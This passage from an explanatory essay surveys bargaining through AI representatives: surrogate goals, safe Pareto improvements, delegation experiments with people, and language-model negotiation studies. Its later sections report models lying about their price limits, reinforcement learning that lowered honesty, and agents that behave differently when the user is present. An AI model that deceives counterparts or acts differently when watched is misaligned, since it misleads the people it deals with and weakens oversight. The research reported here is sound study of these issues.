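1. Alice learns that the agent would react to either threat in the same way.
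2. She threatens to burn $100 unless Bob withdraws.
3. The agent gives in exactly as often as it would have given in to the threat of ads.
4. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she has lost $100, as she would have with the ads, but Bob's business is unharmed.

To see who gains, suppose a withdrawal would leave Bob 300 worse off and Alice 250 better off, while the ads would leave Bob 500 worse off. Suppose also that the agent gives in 60% of the time and that Alice carries out every threat that fails.

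| Alice's threat | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| To run the ads | +110 | −380 |
| To burn $100 | +110 | −180 |

Bob is 200 better off on average and Alice is no worse off. He still loses the market as often as before, because the surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that fail.

### Getting Alice to switch

Alice will switch to the new threat only if it earns her at least 110, as the old one does. That depends on how much she would lose by carrying it out and how often the agent gives in to it.

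| Money Alice would burn | How often the agent gives in | Alice expects | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 60% | 110 | makes either threat |
| $95 | 60% | 112 | threatens to burn money |
| $100 | 30% | 5 | threatens to run the ads |
| $150 | 60% | 90 | threatens to run the ads |
| $20 | 60% | 142 | threatens to burn money |

If the two threats are equally good for Alice, she may still choose the ads. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against his real interests. But the agent would then also respond differently to a threatener who never noticed the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the new threat slightly cheaper to carry out, as in the row with $95. The discount also compensates Alice for the risk that the agent won't respond as promised.

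A large discount would attract new threats. Someone who would gain only 60 from Bob's withdrawal expects to lose 4 by threatening him with the ads, so she doesn't threaten him. If the agent takes the burning of $20 as seriously as the ads, she expects to gain 28 by threatening to burn the money.

Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about her burning money. If she thinks it is a ruse, she threatens the real goal instead. The agent still has that goal and responds as it always would have, so Bob is no worse off than if he had changed nothing. Tobias Baumann considered this case in his 2017 post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which introduced surrogate goals after Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea to him.

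Baumann also noticed that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, since advertising the goal invites threats against it. It is therefore easier to announce the change before making it. He expected advanced AI systems to have less trouble proving they have such a goal, because one might be able to run a faithful simulation of another, or a developer could build the goal in from the start.

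Baumann's own example was a person who fears being killed and makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the new goal wouldn't distract her from her other ones. If she had chosen the goal of preventing murder, a single death threat would have targeted both her surrogate goal and her real one. A threatener who wanted to raise the stakes might still threaten to kill her as well as create the sphere, so Baumann suggested that she treat larger spheres as worse, which would let the threatener raise the stakes by building a bigger one instead.

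Changes in mining technology could alter the cost of making a sphere, making threats against her more or less attractive. Baumann therefore wanted a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten whenever the real goal does. Burning money works fairly well, because burning $100 costs Alice the same as spending it on ads. He found the problem harder when several people share a goal. If the victim's relatives also want her to live and each picks a different surrogate, a threatener may go back to death threats because these pressure the whole family at once.

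### Telling a surrogate goal from a bid for better terms

Suppose Alice follows the original-values rule and deals with the agent as though it had Bob's values. Bob doesn't care whether she burns her money, so she threatens to run the ads. She still expects 110, but Bob's expected loss goes back up from 180 to 380.

The rule is only meant to stop makers from profiting at her expense, so Alice could ask whether the change leaves her worse off than dealing with Bob himself would. The selling agent fails this test, because the buyer can no longer get the item for 50. A surrogate goal on its own passes, because the old threat works as well as before and Alice has gained another option.

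However, Bob could use a surrogate goal to hide that he has also made his agent tougher. Suppose he cuts the rate at which the agent gives in to either threat from 60% to 45%. Alice's expected gain falls from 110 to 57.50. She can check that the agent treats the two threats alike, but that check doesn't show how often it would have given in if Bob had left it alone. She needs the same kind of evidence as the buyer who suspected the selling agent, such as dated copies of Bob's agent from before and after the change.

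Bob has his own reason not to worsen Alice's prospects. Baumann warned that threateners may punish changes that hurt them, to discourage others from making such changes. The punishment would target the victim's real interests, because those are what he cares about when deciding whether to alter his agent.

### Changes that help whatever the strategies

Bob's surrogate goal helps him whether his agent gives in to 10% of threats or 90%, and he doesn't need to know which. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer built a general theory around this property, in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, write the definition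 as follows. If p is the list of strategies the agents would have used, f(p) is the list after the change, and Uᵢ is the payoff to side i, then

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every side i and every p,

and at least one side must do strictly better for some p.

For example, two countries that are about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each wins with the probability that it would have won the war. Unlike the Nash solution, this doesn't require them to agree on a fair division of the territory.

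It is often hard to say how people would have played a game, so Oesterheld and Conitzer compare games with each other. They use two assumptions, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, restate:

- Removing an action that is always worse for a player than some other action doesn't change how people play the rest of the game.
- People play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the zero point and unit of each player's payoffs.

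*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies these assumptions to a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other. Each pair lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

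Player 2 never concedes, because swerving is better for him whatever player 1 does. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can use it if they can pay each other. They agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they commit in advance to what they will do for each pair of answers. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", for instance, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The new game has these payoffs:

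| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

No outcome is worse for either player than the matching outcome in the original game, and most are better. The players have no more reason to take risks than before, because the harm from a clash and the reward for daring have shrunk in the same proportion. In the original game, a player who dared instead of swerving gained 2 if the other swerved and lost 10 if the other dared. In the new game, those figures are 1 and 5.

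The assumption about zero points and units is the same idea as the first of Nash's properties, and Roth and Malouf's experiments showed that people don't always follow it when they can compare winnings. This may not matter much here, since the new game changes both players' payoffs by the same formula. In another of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's examples, only player 1's payoffs improve, and a human player 2 might well resent that.

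### Whether each side would take part

A change that would benefit everyone still has to appeal to each side separately. DiGiovanni and colleagues studied when this happens, using programs that can read each other's code before they act. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, nobody meets and both principals get nothing.

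Each principal may expect the other's program to give way to one that never concedes. A principal who believes this does best to choose a program that always picks the principal's favourite slot. If both do so, one program picks slot 1, the other picks slot 2, and there is no meeting.

Now suppose each principal adds a renegotiation clause. The programs make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash and both programs have matching clauses, they meet at slot 3 and each principal gets 1 instead of 0. A program with the clause treats a program without one exactly as before.

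DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player will be willing to add some clause of this kind if the players are certain that nobody will punish it. This means that, whenever two programs fail to renegotiate, each treats the other as it would have without the clause. The clause then costs nothing when it isn't used and helps when it is. (They also assume that a player who is indifferent will add the clause.)

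The players might still want different clauses. One might propose settling every clash at slot 1 and the other at slot 2, which would bring back the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by showing that similar assumptions guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto optimal outcome. In the meeting example that is 1 each, the payoffs from slot 3. They also showed that their assumptions don't guarantee anything better.

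This guarantee doesn't help either party in the sale. The seller's worst Pareto optimal outcome is a price of 0 and the buyer's is a price of 100, and each is no better for that party than no sale. The guarantee matters when conflict is worse than surrender, as it is for Bob, who would lose 500 from the ads but only 300 by withdrawing.

A lot depends on the assumption about punishment. A principal whose program gives way gets 1. With the clause, a principal whose program insists also gets at least 1 and might get 3, so principals no longer have a reason to give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk answers that each side can offer the fallback only to counterparts who don't bargain harder because of it. A counterpart who did bargain harder would lose the fallback, and without it, bargaining harder is no longer safe.

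The Center acknowledges that one published algorithm needs reworking because it makes the offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. It also doubts that agents will always respond to such fine details. They might set their demands by something cruder, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The proofs assume that both sides commit at the same time and can verify exactly what the other would have done in different circumstances.

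### When softer conflicts lead to higher demands

People who carry insurance may take more risks, and bargainers who expect a soft landing may demand more. A counterpart who foresees this will refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in its 2026 agenda, describes two conditions that might reassure such a counterpart:

- *Participation independence:* the agent makes the same demands as it would if the counterpart had refused to take part.
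- *Foreknowledge independence:* the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart would refuse.

An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose it demands 60% of a pie from everybody, whether they take part or not. If it had known in advance that its counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded only 50%, because a clash would have been more dangerous.

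The argument for participation independence is that the counterpart can't lower the agent's demand by refusing to take part, so taking part doesn't weaken the counterpart's position. Foreknowledge independence protects against the danger that the agent raises its demand and then meets a counterpart who won't take part in any safe Pareto improvement. Suppose that counterpart demands 50%. They would have reached a deal if the agent had stuck to 50%, but it demands 60%, so they fight, and nothing makes the fight less harmful. The Center considers the exact argument for this condition less clear and hasn't settled whether the condition is necessary.

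Whether the conditions hold may depend on the order of the maker's decisions. If Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal and then lets it decide how firmly to resist, the agent has something to lose, because it wants to stop Alice from burning money. Suppose instead that Bob first decides how firmly the agent will resist, knowing that he will add the surrogate goal later. He expects to lose nothing if the agent refuses and 300 if it gives in, so he tells it to refuse every time. If Alice finds out, she gains nothing by threatening to burn money.

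The Center therefore suspects that surrogate goals work only if makers adopt them before any other bargaining commitment. Baumann recommended the same order for another reason. If a victim adopts a surrogate goal before any tougher defence against threats, people who want to punish the victim for that defence will aim at the surrogate.

Oesterheld points out that the problem can start long before the negotiation. If someone plans to hand over his resources in 20 years to an AI with surrogate goals, he may make many decisions differently until then, including how he trains his AI systems. A firm could also cause the problem unintentionally by repeatedly copying whichever agents lost the least. If most threats were harmless, agents that always refused would spread. The danger is smaller when an agent adopts the goal and then makes every later decision itself, or when the negotiation is a one-time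 event that nobody prepared for.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center imagines a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. That seems right only if the company can trust the AI to judge what counts as a surrogate goal.

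### Objections to surrogate goals

Yudkowsky objected that an agent wouldn't want to keep a surrogate goal. Once the woman in Baumann's example cares about platinum spheres, she is vulnerable to threats against them, so she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal or to stop caring about them. Baumann replied that she could also make herself value keeping her new goals, and he didn't think the problem was insurmountable.

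A commenter on Baumann's post doubted that a ban on changing the goal would be enough. The agent might instead change how it makes decisions so that it resists extortion, or even end its own existence to avoid threats. The commenter preferred a surrogate goal about something that sometimes happens anyway and takes few resources to prevent, because the agent would have a reason to keep caring about it even if nobody made threats. But such a goal would interfere more with the agent's ordinary work.

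Oesterheld, who helped to develop the theory, has raised a different objection to it, which the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises. A safe Pareto improvement is better than the strategies people would otherwise have used, but not necessarily better than every other strategy they could have chosen. Bob's surrogate goal cuts his expected loss from 380 to 180, but if he could convince Alice in advance that his agent never gives in to threats, she would have no reason to make one and he would lose nothing.

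This objection shows that Bob should compare more options, but the surrogate goal can still be useful. A policy of never giving in hurts Alice, and it can go badly if she doesn't believe it or has already committed herself. The renegotiation clauses that DiGiovanni and colleagues propose partly avoid this difficulty because a player can add them to any program, including one that never gives in.

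### How widely such improvements apply

A surrogate goal requires Alice to inspect the agent's values, but other safe Pareto improvements use promises that are easier to check. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Sauerberg and colleagues have applied the theory to commitments that people can verify afterwards. The agreement in the game of Chicken could work this way, because once the players have shown their papers, each can see whether the other does what they promised.

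Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete if the assumptions about how games relate can take any form, so no known method is fast in every case. Under natural assumptions, such as the two they use, a computer can find the answer efficiently by chaining comparisons between games.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often safe Pareto improvements exist in 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made these improvements much more common and much larger than in earlier versions of the theory. Surprisingly, letting players destroy some of their own gains also helped, because this can keep the new game's payoffs in proportion to the old game's. But payments also gave the players more to disagree about when choosing among several improvements. Random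 games may not resemble real disputes, so the results are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often people could use them.

The two also proposed a scheme that brings in an outsider and works in almost any game where the players' total gain can vary. In the sale, suppose the buyer and seller make incompatible demands one time in ten. They could sell an outsider a contract that pays 100 whenever this happens. To fund the payment, they would trade anyway and give the outsider the whole gain of 100, so each would get nothing from the trade, as before. An outsider who knows the odds would pay up to 10 for the contract, and the buyer and seller would share that money whether or not their demands clash.

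The contract must not affect how the buyer and seller bargain. They can't make other commitments before selling it to the outsider, or they could raise its price by promising to be stubborn. The outsider must have no influence over the talks. The buyer and seller must also learn nothing about each other from the contract's price, which an independent party could keep secret until the talks end. The outsider could lose money, as in any ordinary gamble, so the improvement is safe only for the buyer and seller.

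### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its business directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in another it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

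In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore silly ones. The experiment measures whether a model can apply its usual response to a new threat, but provides little evidence of how it would respond to threats without these instructions.

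They compared four methods:

- *A simple prompt* explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trained GPT-3.5 further on examples in which surrogate threats received the responses that ordinary threats would have received.
- *Three steps* used a separate conversation for each task. The model first checked for a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
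- *Three steps with a trained translator* added fine-tuning for the rewriting step.

Because the conversations are separate, the responding model has no information that the original threat was a surrogate. If it did, it might be less likely to give in, since it could infer that the user would not really be harmed.

For each scenario, the researchers estimated how often the model gave in from 20 responses. They then compared the rate under the surrogate threat with the rate under the ordinary threat before any change, and averaged the squared differences. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points in the chance of giving in.

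The researchers also used 1,216 other situations to test whether the models would start protecting money when nobody had made a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire that threatens a house full of cash.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | much worse than the others | a little over 5%, or more than 10% if the model couldn't reason first |
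| Fine-tuning | best | about 9% |
| Three steps | close second | at most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The ranking for surrogate threats was the same for every model tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more powerful GPT-4.

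The simple prompt also had the worst side effects. It changed how models responded to ordinary threats, and it made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's test scores didn't drop, but it refused far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about its goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the standard tests. The researchers preferred the three-step method overall, because a model that finds no surrogate threat handles the question as it normally would.

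These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may follow a simple prompt better. A more lasting limitation is that nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make, so the results show that a model can respond to both threats in nearly the same way, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch threats. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

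They also expect harder cases when the victim can do more than give in or refuse. For example, Bob's agent could answer hostile ads with a positive campaign, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

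## Experiments with human and AI representatives

In theory, a tough representative gets better terms because the other side concedes, knowing what the representative will refuse. Real opponents may instead resent whoever sent the representative, or misjudge what it will accept. Economists have tested the theory on people since about 2000, and newer experiments use language models.

### People who bargain through delegates

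Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested delegation in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a split that the responder can only accept or refuse. Players could act through a delegate and set the delegate's pay for each offer. The opponent could see this pay scheme in only some versions of the experiment.

Proposers got a larger share when they used delegates, whether delegation was required or optional. The theory, however, mainly predicts an advantage for the responder, whose delegate can make a refusal believable, as in Koçkesen and Ok's $6 game. The proposer's offer is already final, so he doesn't need a delegate to commit him to it.

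Fershtman (2007), in *Delegated Trust*, suggested two explanations. Responders may accept a harsh offer more readily from a third party than from the person who profits from it. They may also hesitate to punish the principal by refusing, because that punishes the delegate too. Under either explanation, people treat a delegate differently from a principal, but not because using a delegate commits the principal to an offer. The second explanation would matter less if the delegate were software, unless people also hesitate to punish a program.

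The results for responders are harder to interpret. The responder's share fell when the proposer couldn't see the delegate's contract. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute this to proposers expecting a delegate to be more willing than a principal to accept a low offer. Neither theoretical argument predicts this result, since Katz's implies no effect and Koçkesen and Ok's implies that an agent the responder has paid for should look tough.

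However, Fershtman wrote in his 2007 summary of the experiment that having a delegate gave the responder a strategic advantage. Both statements can be true if the advantage came from delegates whose contracts the proposer could see, as the theory predicts.

*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) reports a later online experiment in which the delegate made the offer for the proposer but no longer had a stake in the result. Each setting had 40 respondents. The median offer that proposers asked for was half of the money, and there was no sign that using a delegate made them more selfish. The lowest offers that responders would accept were also similar across settings.

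This experiment doesn't replicate the 2001 experiment. Refusing an offer cost the intermediary nothing, so responders had no reason to accept one for his sake. Every setting also included an intermediary, so the experiment doesn't directly compare how people treat an intermediary and a principal.

The study does show how representatives interpret instructions. Some proposers could set only a minimum or maximum offer. After accounting for offers that the limit ruled out, the researchers found that intermediaries responded to a limit as they did to a direct request. If the same is true of sales, a seller who tells her representative not to go below 60 may get one who aims for 60, even though she hoped for 80.

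Limits can also cause talks to fail. The 2022 paper describes an experiment by Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in which 6% of face-to-face talks between principals ended without a deal. The figure rose to about 15% when principals could instruct an agent once before the talks, and the price limits they set were the main cause of these failures. Paying the agent a fixed fee rather than a commission made little difference, because principals set tighter limits for agents on a fixed fee. When principals and agents could consult four times, the side with an agent got a larger share.

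### Delegates with tastes of their own

A delegate on a fixed fee may also be generous with the principal's money. Fershtman tested this with economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University, using a trust game. A sender started with 100 points and could pass any number of them to a recipient. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. In some groups, an agent made this decision for the recipient and earned 100 points regardless of the outcome.

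| Who decided how much to return | Groups | Average sent | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient | 10 | 51 | 25% |
| Someone called simply "the agent" | 15 | 64 | 56% |
| Someone called the recipient's agent | 38 | 56–62 | 35–42% |
| Someone called the sender's agent | 46 | 53–60 | 43–51% |

(The ranges cover two ways of paying the agent.) Agents gave back far more of the recipient's money than recipients did. Senders could have profited from this by sending more, but the difference between 51 and 64 could easily be due to chance in groups this small. So the agents' tastes changed the result, but there is little sign that senders adjusted to them.

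Principals who can see how agents behaved before can get tougher agents without changing anyone's incentives. The 2022 paper describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which each principal hired an agent to divide money with a recipient who couldn't refuse. Agents earned a fixed fee each time someone hired them. In the first five rounds, recipients did about as well as they would have without agents. Principals then increasingly hired agents who had given away less, and the recipients' share fell towards what a purely selfish person would give.

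This resembles the firm that copies its most profitable selling agents. But the recipients couldn't refuse, so the experiment can't show whether a buyer would resist agents that a seller had chosen this way.

Opponents don't always give way to a delegate with a tougher contract. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested this with two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Each owner could pay a manager for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, owners should add the bonus because it makes their manager produce more, which leads the rival to cut back. In the experiment, owners rarely added it, and with good reason, because managers with different contracts didn't behave as the theory predicts. The rival managers may have resented the bonus or not worked out how it would affect production.

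### Writing instructions for language models

A prompt lets anyone choose how an AI representative will bargain. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write prompts for AI agents that negotiated for them in an experimental marketplace. The agents all used the same model, but according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes the differences between the deals as an amplified version of the differences between the people.

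A buyer who knows which model he faces may therefore know little about how it will bargain. But the wider range of outcomes doesn't show that people asked for more than they would have settled for in person. Some of the variation could come from carelessly worded instructions that the agents followed more literally than their principals would have wanted.

The two papers that describe this result run different experiments of their own. The 2025 paper tests how people, language models and statistical models bargain when given identical preferences. The 2026 paper compares models from different companies under the same prompt, and separately tests whether a principal's choice of settings changes the outcome.

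*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a larger test of prompts, in a negotiation competition led by researchers at MIT. Entrants wrote prompts for agents that took part in well over 100,000 negotiations. The organisers used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to score how much each prompt emphasised dominance, and also scored prompts for warmth. Warmth was a major factor in success. Dominant prompts helped agents claim a larger share when they reached a deal, but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

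An agent can be friendly while insisting on 80, so a prompt's warmth doesn't show how little the agent will accept. Measuring only completed deals can overstate the benefit of dominance, because it leaves out the sales that toughness loses. The people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, so the scores alone can't prove that warmth caused the success.

People can also use AI without giving up control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied three-player negotiations in which people could use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. A delegate with strange preferences can refuse a price that its user would have accepted, while an adviser with the same preferences can only give bad advice. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) concerns agents that negotiate differently when the user is present. If that effect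 is common, a buyer who reads an agent's prompt may still not know how it will bargain.

### Language models haggling over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen gave language models different information about each other's price limits. The models bargain as buyer and seller over a cheap product such as a kilogram of rice. If they fail to agree, the buyer can, for instance, get the rice elsewhere for $2 and the seller can sell it elsewhere for $1. With those prices, the Nash solution is $1.50.

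The agents had six rounds of a sealed-price game like the one Heifetz and colleagues studied, but each could send a message with its price. The researchers drew new limits for every game so that a worthwhile deal always existed. Depending on the game, both agents knew both limits, only one did, or each knew only its own limit and the range the other's fell in.

Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself in 320 games over ten products. They reached a deal in at least 97.5% of games under every condition. The table shows how they divided the gain from trade, counting a failed deal as zero.

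| Model | Seller's share when both knew both limits | Seller's share when only the seller knew both | Buyer's share when only the buyer knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% | 35% |

When both agents knew both limits, they divided the gain fairly evenly. When only one agent knew both, it got less than half. The researchers had expected the better-informed agent to get most of the gain, based on game theory. In the rice example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that knew both limits would have sold for about $1.29 on average.

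Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agent opened with an extreme price and the informed agent moved towards it. At one point they also blame misleading claims by informed agents and too much trust from uninformed ones, but that combination should have favoured the informed side.

The instructions may have contributed to the reversal. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer's prompt gave a range for the seller's limit but didn't mention that the seller knew the buyer's limit. The buyer could therefore bluff as if its own limit were secret. In standard models, both sides know who has the information. The predictions also come from games in which one side makes a final offer or gains by delaying, whereas these agents named prices at the same time. The researchers found similar behaviour in a few preliminary games with alternating offers.

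### Did the models lie?

GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4, based on their messages and true limits. A score of 0 meant an outright lie about the limit, 1 meant a misleading claim, and 2 meant withholding harmful information without misleading anyone. When only one agent knew both limits, that agent's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. A similar scale measured how readily the uninformed agents trusted the other side, with 2 meaning that they judged its claims critically. They scored between 2.2 and 2.7.

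Some of the lies were blunt. In one game, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could have sold a loaf elsewhere for $1.32 but told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30. The seller took about three quarters of the gain from the trade, so the lie may well have earned it more money.

The overall results can't show whether lying usually helps an agent get a better deal. Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest model on average, yet all five models got about half of the available gain. When a model bargains with itself and nearly always reaches a deal, whatever one copy gains comes from the other, so the average has to be about half. A better test would match honest and dishonest agents against the same opponent.

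### Training an agent for profit

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In each practice game, they rewarded the agent with the share of the gain it captured, or nothing if there was no deal. They gave no reward for lying. They compared the trained and untrained versions in about 320 pairs of games for each condition, with the same limits in both games of a pair.

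In games where only the buyer knew both limits, the condition it was trained under, training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the gap between the limits, or 45 cents in the rice example. The buyer's honesty score fell by about a third of a point.

Training the seller produced a similar change in the other direction. The next table covers two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which restrict changes to the model in different ways. In these games, only the seller knew both limits.

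| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the gap between the limits | +35% | +47% |
| Share of games that ended in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Seller's average share of the gain, counting failed deals | +31 points | +18 points |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.44 | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO got higher prices but gained less overall, because it lost more than twice as many deals. Its average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so a sensible buyer would have refused and shopped elsewhere. The untrained model was a weak buyer. In one example, it opened the bidding for a bag of salt at $6.17, the most it should have been willing to pay. The results may overstate what the same training would gain against a stronger buyer.

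The judge may have counted some tough offers as dishonest, so the fall in honesty scores doesn't necessarily mean that the agents told more lies. The researchers note that the messages stayed bland while the prices became more extreme. In another game over the salt, a trained seller opened with a polite remark about wanting a fair deal and asked for $7. It sold at $6.50 and received an honesty score of 0.

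A trained seller can hold out for $7 without claiming anything false, which matters for the comparison between lying and altering an agent's values. But this seller isn't quite a made agent like the one in the sale. The researchers rewarded it for profit above its true limit, which trained it to pursue its principal's interests more aggressively, not to want something different.

The buyers also couldn't respond to the training as a choice the seller's side had made, because their prompts didn't mention it and the researchers kept the buyers unchanged while they trained the seller. No agent remembered earlier games, so a buyer couldn't discourage future sellers by refusing. Researchers could test this directly by telling some buyers that the seller's developer had trained it to raise prices, then comparing their decisions with those of buyers who weren't told. Fershtman and Gneezy came closer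 to this with people, by varying whether opponents could see a delegate's incentives.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. Prices generally moved in the seller's favour, and fewer games ended in a deal. In games where only the buyer knew both limits, training with CISPO raised the seller's share of the possible gain by 15 percentage points and lowered the buyer's by 22, so their combined share fell from 90% to 83%. The makers in the sale example also risk losing deals when both send tough agents, but they choose their agents separately. Because one model played both roles here, the experiment doesn't test what would happen if rival developers each trained an agent in response to the other's.
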